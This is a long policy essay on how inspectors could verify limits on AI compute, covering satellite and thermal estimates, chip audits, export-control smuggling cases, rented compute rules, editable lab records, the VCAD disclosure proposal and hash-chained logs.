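Several estimates together can be more accurate than one. Epoch AI has six for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, some based on reported power capacity and others on Epoch's cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause an error much larger than this spread. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the cooling model gave 1.5 GW, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building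 of that size. The method also can't yet handle Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one tool among several for checking compliance with future AI agreements. It draws on Epoch AI's project, to which its author contributed, so it isn't really an independent assessment of the method.

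Satellite estimates have already contradicted a public claim. In January 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site then grew quickly, and by mid-June Epoch AI estimated at least 830 MW of server power, based partly on the company's filing. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the generating equipment about 900 MW. Cooling and generation are useful evidence because outsiders can count the equipment without asking the company.

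All of these figures are capacities, and a chiller looks much the same from above whether or not it is running near capacity. Infrared images can help tell the difference. Wasil and colleagues point out that GPUs give off heat that is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because data center chips run and need cooling around the clock.

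### The turbines in Memphis

A dispute over xAI's first Memphis site shows what a thermal camera can add. xAI had installed gas turbines to power the site and applied for a permit to run 15. On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that opposed the turbines, obtained aerial photographs showing 35, according to its timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

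Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, who had been in contact with xAI, answered at a public forum. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he said, adding that the others were in storage on the site. The quotation is from a Guardian article that e-mc2.gr reposted as *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*. On April 24 the group flew over again with a thermal camera. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reported that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

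The first flight showed how many turbines were on the site. It couldn't test the mayor's answer about how many were running, but the second flight could.

An inspector would want the original images, because the group was a party to the dispute and later represented the NAACP, a civil rights organization, in a lawsuit against xAI. The thermal flight also took place some days after the mayor spoke, and xAI could have started more turbines in between. Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis* reports the group's estimate that the 35 turbines could generate 421 MW together, but the images don't show how much they were producing, since a hot turbine isn't necessarily running at full power.

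A rough power estimate also casts doubt on the mayor's figure. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 200,000 accelerators by February 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts each and an assumed PUE of 1.2, they would need about 336 MW at full load. The data firm Cleanview gives about 16.5 MW for each turbine of the model named in the permit, so 15 turbines could supply about 248 MW. Unless many of the chips were idle, the remaining 88 MW would have had to come from the grid, batteries or other turbines. The gap doesn't prove the mayor's figure wrong, but an inspector could have used it to decide where to point the camera.

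An official statement soon afterward fitted the images better than the mayor's answer did. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that the site had connected to a new substation, and that the temporary turbines had been powering the site's chips before then. It didn't say how many had run at once.

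Journalists have since used the same technique. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* presents thermal drone footage, shot in late January 2026, of turbines running without a state permit at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi.

### What the readings leave open

On-site generation is the most obvious gap in a grid meter's record. Cleanview estimates that xAI's first site now has 300 MW of grid power and about 198 MW of turbines. If all of it were in use, the utility's bill would leave out about two-fifths of the supply. The turbines for Colossus 2 are in a different U.S. state from the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so an inspector who searched only the data center's grounds would not find them.

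Batteries barely change a month's total, but they make comparisons over short periods unreliable. The first Memphis site has 150 MW of batteries, equal to its grid supply when the Chamber announced them, so the grid meter could briefly show far less power than the building was using.

Power and heat readings for a whole site also can't show how much of it each company uses. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, and the owner. If an agreement limits each lab separately, the site's readings won't show whether any of them has exceeded its limit. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity at the first Colossus site. One company's work could replace another's there without changing the site's power or heat.

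Throttling, or running chips below their full speed, also affects the estimate. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip's operations rise in proportion to its clock speed, while its power use rises faster, so slower chips can do more work per unit of energy. If the example site limited its accelerators to 1.5 kilowatts each, the same 83 MW would run about 55,600 of them instead of 46,000. Some variation is not deliberate, such as the 1–2% change in throughput with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

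To get from energy to computation, Baker and colleagues multiply the power at each moment by the chips' efficiency and add up the results:

operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the chips' power draw at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule. The meter measures P, but the inspector has to model e, which depends on the type of operation, how often the chips fetch data from memory, and their clock speed, temperature and wear.

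Baker and colleagues think that estimating the number of operations from power readings may be feasible with small errors for any given workload. If the workload is unknown, however, a reading may fit several counts, such as one for training and another for inference. In their example, one server could have done 100 operations of type A or 200 of type B, and a second could have done 200 of type A or 100 of type B. The same readings would then fit a total as low as 200 operations or as high as 400. They propose accepting only declarations in which the servers are used about as efficiently as possible. A lab that claimed a total of 200 would have to explain why it gave each server the type of work it was worse at.

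Efficiency also changes when a lab replaces its chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha data center has 237 MW of power for computing and the capacity of 199,000 H100s, measured by peak 8-bit performance. For 2028 it projects 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity grew to about four and a half times its present level. A limit set in megawatts would therefore permit more computation each time a lab upgraded its chips.

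The same figures show that power alone gives an inspector only a loose upper limit on computing capacity. At the efficiency projected for 2028, the 237 MW at Omaha could support the equivalent of about 540,000 H100s, 2.7 times the current estimate. Until someone has checked which chips are in the racks, the inspector has to allow for the larger number.

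## Counting chips, and finding the ones not counted

An inspector can learn which chips are in the racks by counting them, but not by reading a power meter. The count should also be exact, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas the power estimate for the 100 MW site could be off by about 2,300 accelerators.

The number of accelerators limits how many GPU-hours a lab can run, so an inspector who misses some will calculate too low a limit. If the imaginary lab has 200 uncounted accelerators, it can run 144,000 more GPU-hours a month than the inspector thinks. The accelerator model also matters, since a new accelerator can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one.

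So the inspector has to establish that the counted chips are what the lab claims, and that the lab has no others.

### How a count works

The lab first declares an inventory listing every accelerator by model, serial number and rack position. This inventory is an editable record, and the rest of the procedure tests it.

The inspector then picks units at random, without telling the lab beforehand, and checks them in two directions. The inspector picks entries on the list and looks for the chips, to test whether the listed chips exist. The inspector also picks chips in the racks and looks for their entries, in case the lab left any off the list. Financial auditors check warehouse stock in much the same way. A small sample can reveal a large problem. If 2,800 of 20,000 listed accelerators were missing, 30 random picks from the list would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

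For each unit in the sample, the inspector compares two copies of the serial number. A data center GPU usually has one printed on the board and one that software can read, and the two should match. The inspector should read the electronic copy with their own computer, because the operator controls what its machines report.

The inspector next compares the inventory with the chip maker's shipment list, which the lab doesn't control. This can reveal chips in a building the inspector has never seen. If the maker shipped 22,000 accelerators to the lab and the lab can show only 20,000, it has to explain where the other 2,000 went. But a shipment list shows only who first received the chips, which may have changed hands since. Many chips pass through a server manufacturer before reaching a lab, so the inspector may need records from several companies to trace them.

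Finally, the inspector tests whether each sampled unit works, by running a calculation with a known answer that only the declared hardware model could finish in the time allowed. A meter on the server's power cable can confirm that the calculation is running there and not on another machine.

### Presence, identity and function

These steps test three different claims about a unit. Presence means that an object of the right appearance is where the inventory puts it. Identity means that it is the particular unit on the list. Function means that it performs as the declared model should. Each can be true while the others are false:

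| What the inspector finds | Presence | Identity | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed accelerator, burned out | True | True | False |
| A working accelerator with the wrong serial number | True | False | True |
| The listed accelerator, answering over the network from another building | False | True | True |
| A non-working replica with a false label | True | False | False |

A simple count checks only whether chips are present, and real chips can be given a false identity. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged a New York resident with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels on chips with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, an undercover agent watched the relabeling at a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. An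 inspector looking for Nvidia labels would have missed those chips, but a function test would probably have identified them.

The prosecutors also charged a second man with helping to recruit inspectors for the mislabeled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. If that is true, a report from those inspectors would have been of very little use, however carefully they counted, which is why the outsider who needs the count should choose the inspectors.

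### The staged servers

A larger case, also from US export controls, concerns units that alledgedly had the wrong identity and did not work. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that everything in its account, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, is an allegation.

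According to that account, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, then shipped many of them to China without a license. The manufacturer's compliance team wanted to check that the servers were where they should be, so the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers, at the storage sites. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, after one defendant and a broker had changed labels and serial number stickers.

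One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as November 2. The third man had not yet appeared in court, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on those counts, but not the charges against the other two or every detail in the indictment.

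If the prosecutors' account is right, an inspector counting servers would have found thousands of objects in the right place with plausible labels. Testing whether even a few of them worked would have exposed the replicas. However, servers in storage are the hardest to test this way because they are unplugged, so they draw no power and give off no heat. It would be sensible to treat boxed units as unverified until a random sample has run.

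The manufacturer's shipment list would not have exposed the scheme, because it would have correctly shown the Southeast Asian company as the buyer, and the false documents allegedly named the same company as the final user. But surveillance cameras recorded the defendant and the broker preparing the dummies, so the records as a whole were less consistent than they looked.

A Taiwanese case suggests an easier way to check a buyer's story. Prosecutors there charged eight people in August over the resale of advanced servers to China. Staff from Super Micro and Nvidia had visited the buyer's rented data center space in September 2025, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. The prosecutors allege that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch concealed that the space couldn't support the 130 servers on order. A defendant from the company that provided the space denies any crime and compares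 its role to a landlord's. If each server held eight accelerators, the order would have needed about 1.9 MW before cooling, and the visitors could have compared that with the room's electrical rating.

### Buildings that nobody declared

A lab could pass all of these tests and still do forbidden research in a building it never declared. Scher and Thiergart would look mainly for the missing chips rather than the building, because they think that secret data centers may be hard to detect and that better distributed training methods will let many data centers effectively work as one. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so inspectors could monitor it. They would establish where the chips are at one point in time, either through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then track them.

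This approach fails if smugglers can take chips out of the supply chain unnoticed, which is the subject of the export cases. It also requires inspectors to visit small sites. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of about 5,000 chips that could jointly carry out a large training run. If training can be spread over many sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume, verification has to cover small data centers too. The relevant size may be smaller still for automated research, since the imaginary lab could do all of its hidden research in a month with about 2,800 accelerators.

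Future chips could help by proving roughly where they are. In one proposal that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 750 kilometers away. This could show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not which building it is in. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could answer in its place. The method therefore needs chips that resist tampering better than today's.

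### Rented computation

Renting chips takes less effort than hiding a building, and labs do it openly. Anthropic, for example, agreed to take all the capacity at the first Colossus site. An inspector who counted only the chips in buildings Anthropic owned would miss all of that capacity. A count at the site itself would include the chips but wouldn't show whose work they ran.

The inspector therefore depends on contracts, invoices and the provider's usage records. These can be edited, but the lab doesn't control all of them. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 2 million hidden hours would cost $4 million. They would stay hidden only if both the lab's accounts and the provider's were false or incomplete.

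US chip export controls had the same gap. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether that covered selling the entity time on the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, after the rule, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them abroad, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

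In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule aimed at this practice. Suppliers now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that gives companies from China, or from certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size is small for a leading lab, but it could deliver about 550,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, more than the 400,000 the imaginary lab declares for automated research.

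The rule targets foreign access to chips, but it creates records that an inspector of limits on automated research would also want. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before going ahead. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to restricted companies. Providers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

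Its legal basis is less certain. BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity as a service, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau now appears to claim wider authority. ChinaTalk also points to practical gaps. The rule doesn't currently cover data centers inside the United States, and it exempts chips used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems". Its reach therefore depends partly on the stated purpose of the computation, which counting chips can't verify.

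### How much computation is rented

ChinaTalk estimates that remote access made up about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity in November 2026. Among clusters big enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the share at about a third, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and they depend heavily on its model. In April, its estimate for the overall share was more than a third. Even if the true share is half the current estimate, an inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss about a tenth of the total.

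Outsiders know more about where these chips are than about who uses them. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centers in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could visit all three. But ChinaTalk describes the tenants at such sites only as likely Chinese, because outsiders can see a building and its cooling equipment but not the leases. Users can also get capacity through an intermediary, and an inspector would then need that company's records too to identify the customer.

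Malaysia may start to collect some of the missing information. Its trade minister has said that data centers will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector could compare the two figures, but would still need the customer records to attribute the work to a lab.

### Whether a chip shows its past use

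An inspector can use a chip count to work out how much computation was possible, but would also like to know how much took place. Finished computations don't leave material behind as a reactor does, but they may leave a partial record in the chip itself. Voltage and heat gradually change the transistors in a working chip, so they switch slightly more slowly than when they were new.

Engineers who study counterfeit electronics use this effect to detect recycled chips, which dealers take from old equipment and sell as new. One kind of sensor consists of two ring oscillators on the same chip. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth at a rate set by the speed of its transistors. The first oscillator runs whenever the chip is on, and the second runs only during tests. Use slows the first one more, so the difference between their frequencies indicates roughly how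 long the chip has run. Comparing two oscillators on the same chip also removes much of the ordinary variation between chips.

Using such a sensor to verify a lab's declaration would be harder. The designers have to build it in before the chip is made, and the inspector needs a way to read it that the operator can't interfere with. Measuring one month's use is also much harder than telling a new chip from a used one. In a standard model of one of the main ageing effects, the slowdown grows with about the sixth root of the time in use, so doubling a chip's working time increases the slowdown by only 12%, and a thirteenth month adds about 1% to the effect of the first twelve. Temperature and voltage also change the rate of ageing, and part of the effect reverses while the chip is idle. An inspector would want tests on accelerators with known histories before relying on the readings.

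Measurements of chip ageing may be most useful for checking spares. If a lab declares 2,800 accelerators as spares that have never run, clear signs of ageing would contradict the declaration. They would not show what the chips had been used for, since serving customers ages transistors in the same way as research.

### The case for a registry, and against it

A shipment list goes out of date when the first buyer sells or moves a chip. A registry would stay current by recording each transfer and every chip's location. With a complete registry, an inspector would know before visiting a lab how many chips it should have, and could ask about chips listed at buildings the lab hadn't mentioned.

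Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a scheme of this kind, which is part of Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China to regulate AI. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The post compares this to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies already register and accept inspections with little effect on anyone else's freedom.

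The rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, according to the post, which presents this as a guess. At the post's price of $40,000 for an H100, a 3% increase would be $1,200 per chip, or $24 million for a lab with 20,000 of them. The post predicts that the general fall in the price of computation, about 30% a year, would quickly outweigh this. But the rules could also cause delays, which a price estimate would not include. The medicine rules that the post uses as a comparison barely affect the price of Xanax, but they produce paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. A chip registry that was slow to approve transfers could likewise leave expensive hardware unused for weeks.

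The critics also object that the scheme would amount to a "global panopticon". That phrase comes from the post's summary of their view, and they might state it more carefully. The objection seems weak against a list of serial numbers, because the list would cover costly specialized chips and leave out phones and laptops. It is stronger against other parts of Plan A, such as software that would eventually let either government halt the chips' work. It also has some force against extending a registry to rented computation, because the authorities would then need to identify customers as well as owners. A threshold like the one in the BIS rule would exempt most small customers, but their computation would go uncounted.

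A registry would also be an editable record that needs physical checks. In the staged-server case, an entry based on the alleged false documents would have listed the servers in a warehouse in Southeast Asia, and only someone who tested the units could have shown it was wrong. A new registry would also omit chips that had already been sold. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the tasks that have to begin early, because an inspector who starts later has to find more of them without a reliable list.

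## Records a lab can rewrite

A chip count limits how many GPU-hours a lab could have run in a month. To learn what the lab did run, an inspector has to turn to software that the lab operates itself. The main records are these:

| Record | What it contains | Who can change it | Physical quantity that could contradict a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler's accounting database | Who ran each job, when, and on how many chips | Database administrators | Chip count and power, for the hours only |
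| Code history | Each version of the code, with an author, date and message | Developers, and whoever runs the server | None |
| Experiment tracker | Settings and results of each training run | Researchers, for labels; administrators, for everything | Power, for how long the run lasted |
| Model registry | Which models exist, where their files are and which are in use | Whoever manages releases | Power, loosely, for when training ended |
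| Internal messages | What employees told each other | Senders and administrators, depending on the settings | None |
| Project descriptions | What a team is working on and why | The team | None |

Labs may write some of these tools themselves, but a few well-known programs show how such records usually work.

A job scheduler assigns computations to chips. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, automatically records when each job starts and stops. The person who submits the job supplies its name, any comment, and the account its hours count against. Slurm stores both kinds of entry in the same ordinary database, where an administrator with full access can change either.

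The logged hours can be misleading even if nobody has changed them. Slurm counts the chips it reserved for a job, whether or not the job kept them busy. If a researcher reserves 1,000 accelerators for ten hours and the program stalls after one, the log will show 10,000 GPU-hours, while the power readings may match only about 1,000 GPU-hours of work. That gap is the result of waste rather than a violation.

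Git, the standard program for tracking code history, calculates an identifier for each saved version from that version's contents and the previous version's identifier. Changing an old version therefore changes every later identifier, and anyone who kept an earlier copy can notice. If the lab holds all the copies, though, it can replace them all. Developers also have innocent reasons to rewrite history, such as removing a password saved by mistake. The dates on saved versions are even weaker evidence, because they normally come from the developer's own computer.

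The interface of MLflow, an experiment tracker, doesn't let a researcher overwrite a setting once a run has recorded it, but the researcher can change the run's labels or delete the run. Someone who can edit the underlying database can change the recorded settings too.

Model registries matter most for a waiting period like the one Amodei suggested, because the inspector needs to know when a model was ready. A model can't be ready before its training ends, and training a leading model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. Suppose the registry lists the model as ready on March 1, but the site's power readings are consistent with a training run of that size lasting until April 20. Either the date is wrong or the run produced a different model, and the inspector may find it hard to rule out the second.

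On the messaging service Slack, workspace owners decide whether employees can edit or delete messages and how long Slack keeps them. A conversation may therefore be missing because of an ordinary retention policy. What the messages said doesn't affect any physical quantity that could be checked, though the people who wrote and read them may remember.

Teams revise project descriptions whenever their plans change, and labs have rarely had to write them for outsiders. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, no disclosure requirement covers the vast majority of the information they want about automated AI research. Labs have therefore had little reason either to distort their old descriptions or to keep them accurate.

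### A proposal to log every workload

Nobody designed these records for an inspector. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed a record that would suit an inspector better, a database accounting for all the computation a company uses. Their scheme, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), has four steps.

The first is logging. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the user, who may be a named employee or the holder of an access key. The other fields depend on which of four types the workload belongs to:

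- **Research and development (R&D)** entries include the code and datasets. They also point to any jobs or AI agents that the work started, and to the agent that started it, if there was one.
- **External inference**, which serves customers, has the model, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and whether the output feeds into training. The log also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement.
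- **Internal inference** has the same fields, plus pointers to any research jobs it launched.
- **Monitoring** covers models that watch other workloads, and each entry points to the workloads it watches.

These pointers would be useful for a limit on automated research because they separate jobs an AI agent launched from jobs a person launched. They also make it harder to falsify one entry alone, since changing it may leave another entry pointing to something that no longer fits. But all the entries sit in the same database.

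In the second step, the company uses both AI and human judgment to classify each workload as capabilities work or not. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. The company also estimates its idle capacity, including spares, downtime and racks not yet in use.

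The company has to convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, before it can calculate shares. The conversion ratio affects the result even when every logged hour is accurate. Suppose a lab spends a million hours on new chips for research and a million on H100s for customers. If one new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 71% of the total, but if it counts as two, research takes 67%. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios.

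The third step is a public disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. In the proposal's example, a company uses 64% of its computation for capabilities R&D, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse and 4% for other R&D, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but its output feeds back into training, so it counts as capabilities R&D and brings that total to 66%. The disclosure would also explain the company's methods, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

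The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work. Projects that use more computation would be more likely to enter the sample. If a mislabeled project took up a tenth of the computation in that category, 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of picking it at least once. Because the company writes the descriptions, it could still hide the mislabeling, but it would have to publish a second false statement that employees and competitors can read.

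Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish through a channel where false reports are punished. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect this to lead chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves. Executives could still lie, and employees could still conspire without the leadership knowing.

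VCAD is meant to support a second measure, moving computation away from capabilities work. In the example, the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. Larsen and Dean (2026) published a post with the same title, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

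### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of VCAD is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would create strong pressure to cheat. They number seven attacks, and their diagram places five where workloads enter the database and two between the database and the public disclosure. Two of the attacks that worry them most, doing research on another company's computers and misclassifying capabilities work, can happen without explicit deception. Employees under pressure to meet a target may drift toward work that isn't counted. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither of these things.

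Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is their estimate. They were proposing an untested scheme, so they had no record of auditors' mistakes from which to calculate an error rate. They write that they published relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". A lab could measure the error rate in a trial, for example by letting one team mislabel a known amount of computation and then checking how much of it the auditors found.

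If the 6% is a share of a lab's total computation, it comes to 864,000 GPU-hours a month at the imaginary lab. That is less than half of the 2 million hours the lab hid, so auditors who achieved it should notice something wrong. But they couldn't say much about a violation the size of the 400,000 hours the lab declared for automated research, because 864,000 is more than twice that.

Even accurate shares may not be enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, argues that verifying only coarse totals, such as the split between training and inference, would not be sufficient against covert AI development. VCAD's categories are closer to what a cap on research would restrict, but they depend on someone deciding correctly what each workload was for.

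### One log entry, field by field

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work much as the RAND paper did, into checking the declared uses of computation and looking for hidden ones. Chip counts and power meters help mostly with finding hidden uses. How much they help with checking declared uses depends on which part of a log entry the auditor is trying to verify.

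Suppose the imaginary lab's log lists a job that ran on 2,000 accelerators for 100 hours. As before, a working accelerator draws one kilowatt more than an idle one.

| Field | What the entry shows | Physical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 200,000 | About 200,000 kilowatt-hours above idle |
| Chip type | GB200 | The chips in the racks |
| Time window | 100 hours from March 3 | An extra 2 MW of power during those hours |
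| Model and data | A model version and a dataset | None that an outsider can count, since files can be copied |
| Owner | An engineer's name | None |
| Project | "Search quality" | None |
| Purpose | Serving customers | None |

If the lab halved the hours in this entry, 100,000 kilowatt-hours would be unexplained. If it changed the chip type, the inspector could check the racks for the mismatch. The owner is a real person, but their desk and salary don't connect them to the job.

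Even for the anchored fields, physical records mainly constrain the total. Suppose a research job used 200,000 GPU-hours and a customer job used 300,000 on the same kind of chip. If the lab swapped the two figures in the log, the total would still be 500,000 and would still be consistent with the building's meter. Meters on individual racks would expose the swap only if the inspector knew which racks each job had used, and that information usually also comes from the scheduler.

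In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap with a deployment lag, under which a lab may use only models of at least a certain age for AI research. They rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. An inspector checking a lag would rely less on the hours field and more on the model field. Lifland points out that an auditor would also have to distinguish internal from external work, and make sure that models deployed to customers weren't doing research for the lab itself.

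When a lab rents its chips, the cloud company also has information about some of these fields. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, argues that these companies largely already have the information needed to determine how much computation a customer's workload uses and whether it is, for example, large-scale training or inference. They can learn this without reading confidential data. This is a useful check on the hours and part of the workload type, but not on the purpose.

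Records of a lab's computing can be divided between the lab and its suppliers, as they are at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic обязалась потратить до $567 млрд на вычислительные мощности*, which summarizes a Fortune report on the company's stock-market prospectus, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers, with SpaceX providing Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's own software distributes work among the different kinds of chip. The suppliers can probably confirm how much capacity they provided, but an inspector would most likely have to ask Anthropic why a particular job ran.

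### Many documents from one database

Suppose the imaginary lab gives an inspector its job log, a dashboard that managers use, the internal invoices that charge each team for its hours, a report to the board and a public disclosure. All five show 400,000 GPU-hours for automated research. If software generates the other four from the log, the inspector has one source and four copies. When someone changes the log, the copies change at the next update, and all five agree again without further effort.

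VCAD's public shares are copies in this sense. An auditor who compares them with the company's database will find arithmetic errors and perhaps some careless classification. To test the database itself, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from it, such as a chip count, a supplier's bill or an interview with the engineer who ran the job.

To judge whether a record is independent, the inspector has to trace each figure back to the event that first produced it, because the type of document is a poor guide. A cloud company's invoice and a lab's internal invoice may look alike, but the first comes from the cloud company's metering and the second from the lab's job log. If two figures lead back to the same entry, they count as one piece of evidence.

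Records that match too exactly can be a sign of forgery. A cloud company typically bills from the moment it makes a machine available, while a scheduler counts from the moment a job starts, so honest totals should differ slightly. If both totals were exactly 9,000,000 GPU-hours, the inspector should ask whether someone had copied one from the other. A 1% difference with a known cause would be more reassuring.

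Financial records are partly independent. UA.News reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computation in the second quarter of 2026, its largest operating expense. Most of that money presumably went to suppliers, so a false total would probably require false records elsewhere too, as with rented chips. But the total doesn't show how much went to research. If Anthropic published VCAD shares in the same filing as the total, as Dean and Larsen would like, its executives would face greater legal risk for a false statement, but the shares would still come from the company's own log.

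Copies are most useful when they stop updating. If a director printed the board report in April and kept it at home, a change to the log in May would not change the printed figure, and an inspector who obtained the report could see the difference. A digital fingerprint given to an outsider reveals such changes more reliably.

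## Fixing digital records in advance and recomputing them

The fingerprint that a lab gives to an outsider is usually a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which fit on one line of text. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash if they can't guess the file.

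A lab can deposit a hash of its job log with an outsider every evening without revealing anything about the jobs. An inspector can later hash the log again and compare the two hashes.

An outsider may be able to work out a short record from its hash. If a purpose label can only be "research" or "customer service", they can hash both phrases and see which result matches the lab's hash. To prevent this, the lab adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it reveals the entry.

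### A chain of hashes

The lab can also link each day's hash to the one before:

h<sub>t</sub> = H(h<sub>t−1</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>)

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the day's record, h<sub>t−1</sub> is the previous day's hash, and H is the hash function. As in Git, changing the record for March 3 changes every later hash, so an outsider who kept only the hash for March 31 could detect the change. But that single hash would show only that the log existed in its present form by the end of the month. To show what the log contained on March 3, the lab has to deposit a hash on the evening of March 3.

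The lab can hash the entries in one day's log in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash is left. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the lab reveal one entry and keep the others private. In a log of about a million jobs, the lab would show the inspector the entry and 20 hashes, which are enough to recalculate the final hash that the lab deposited.

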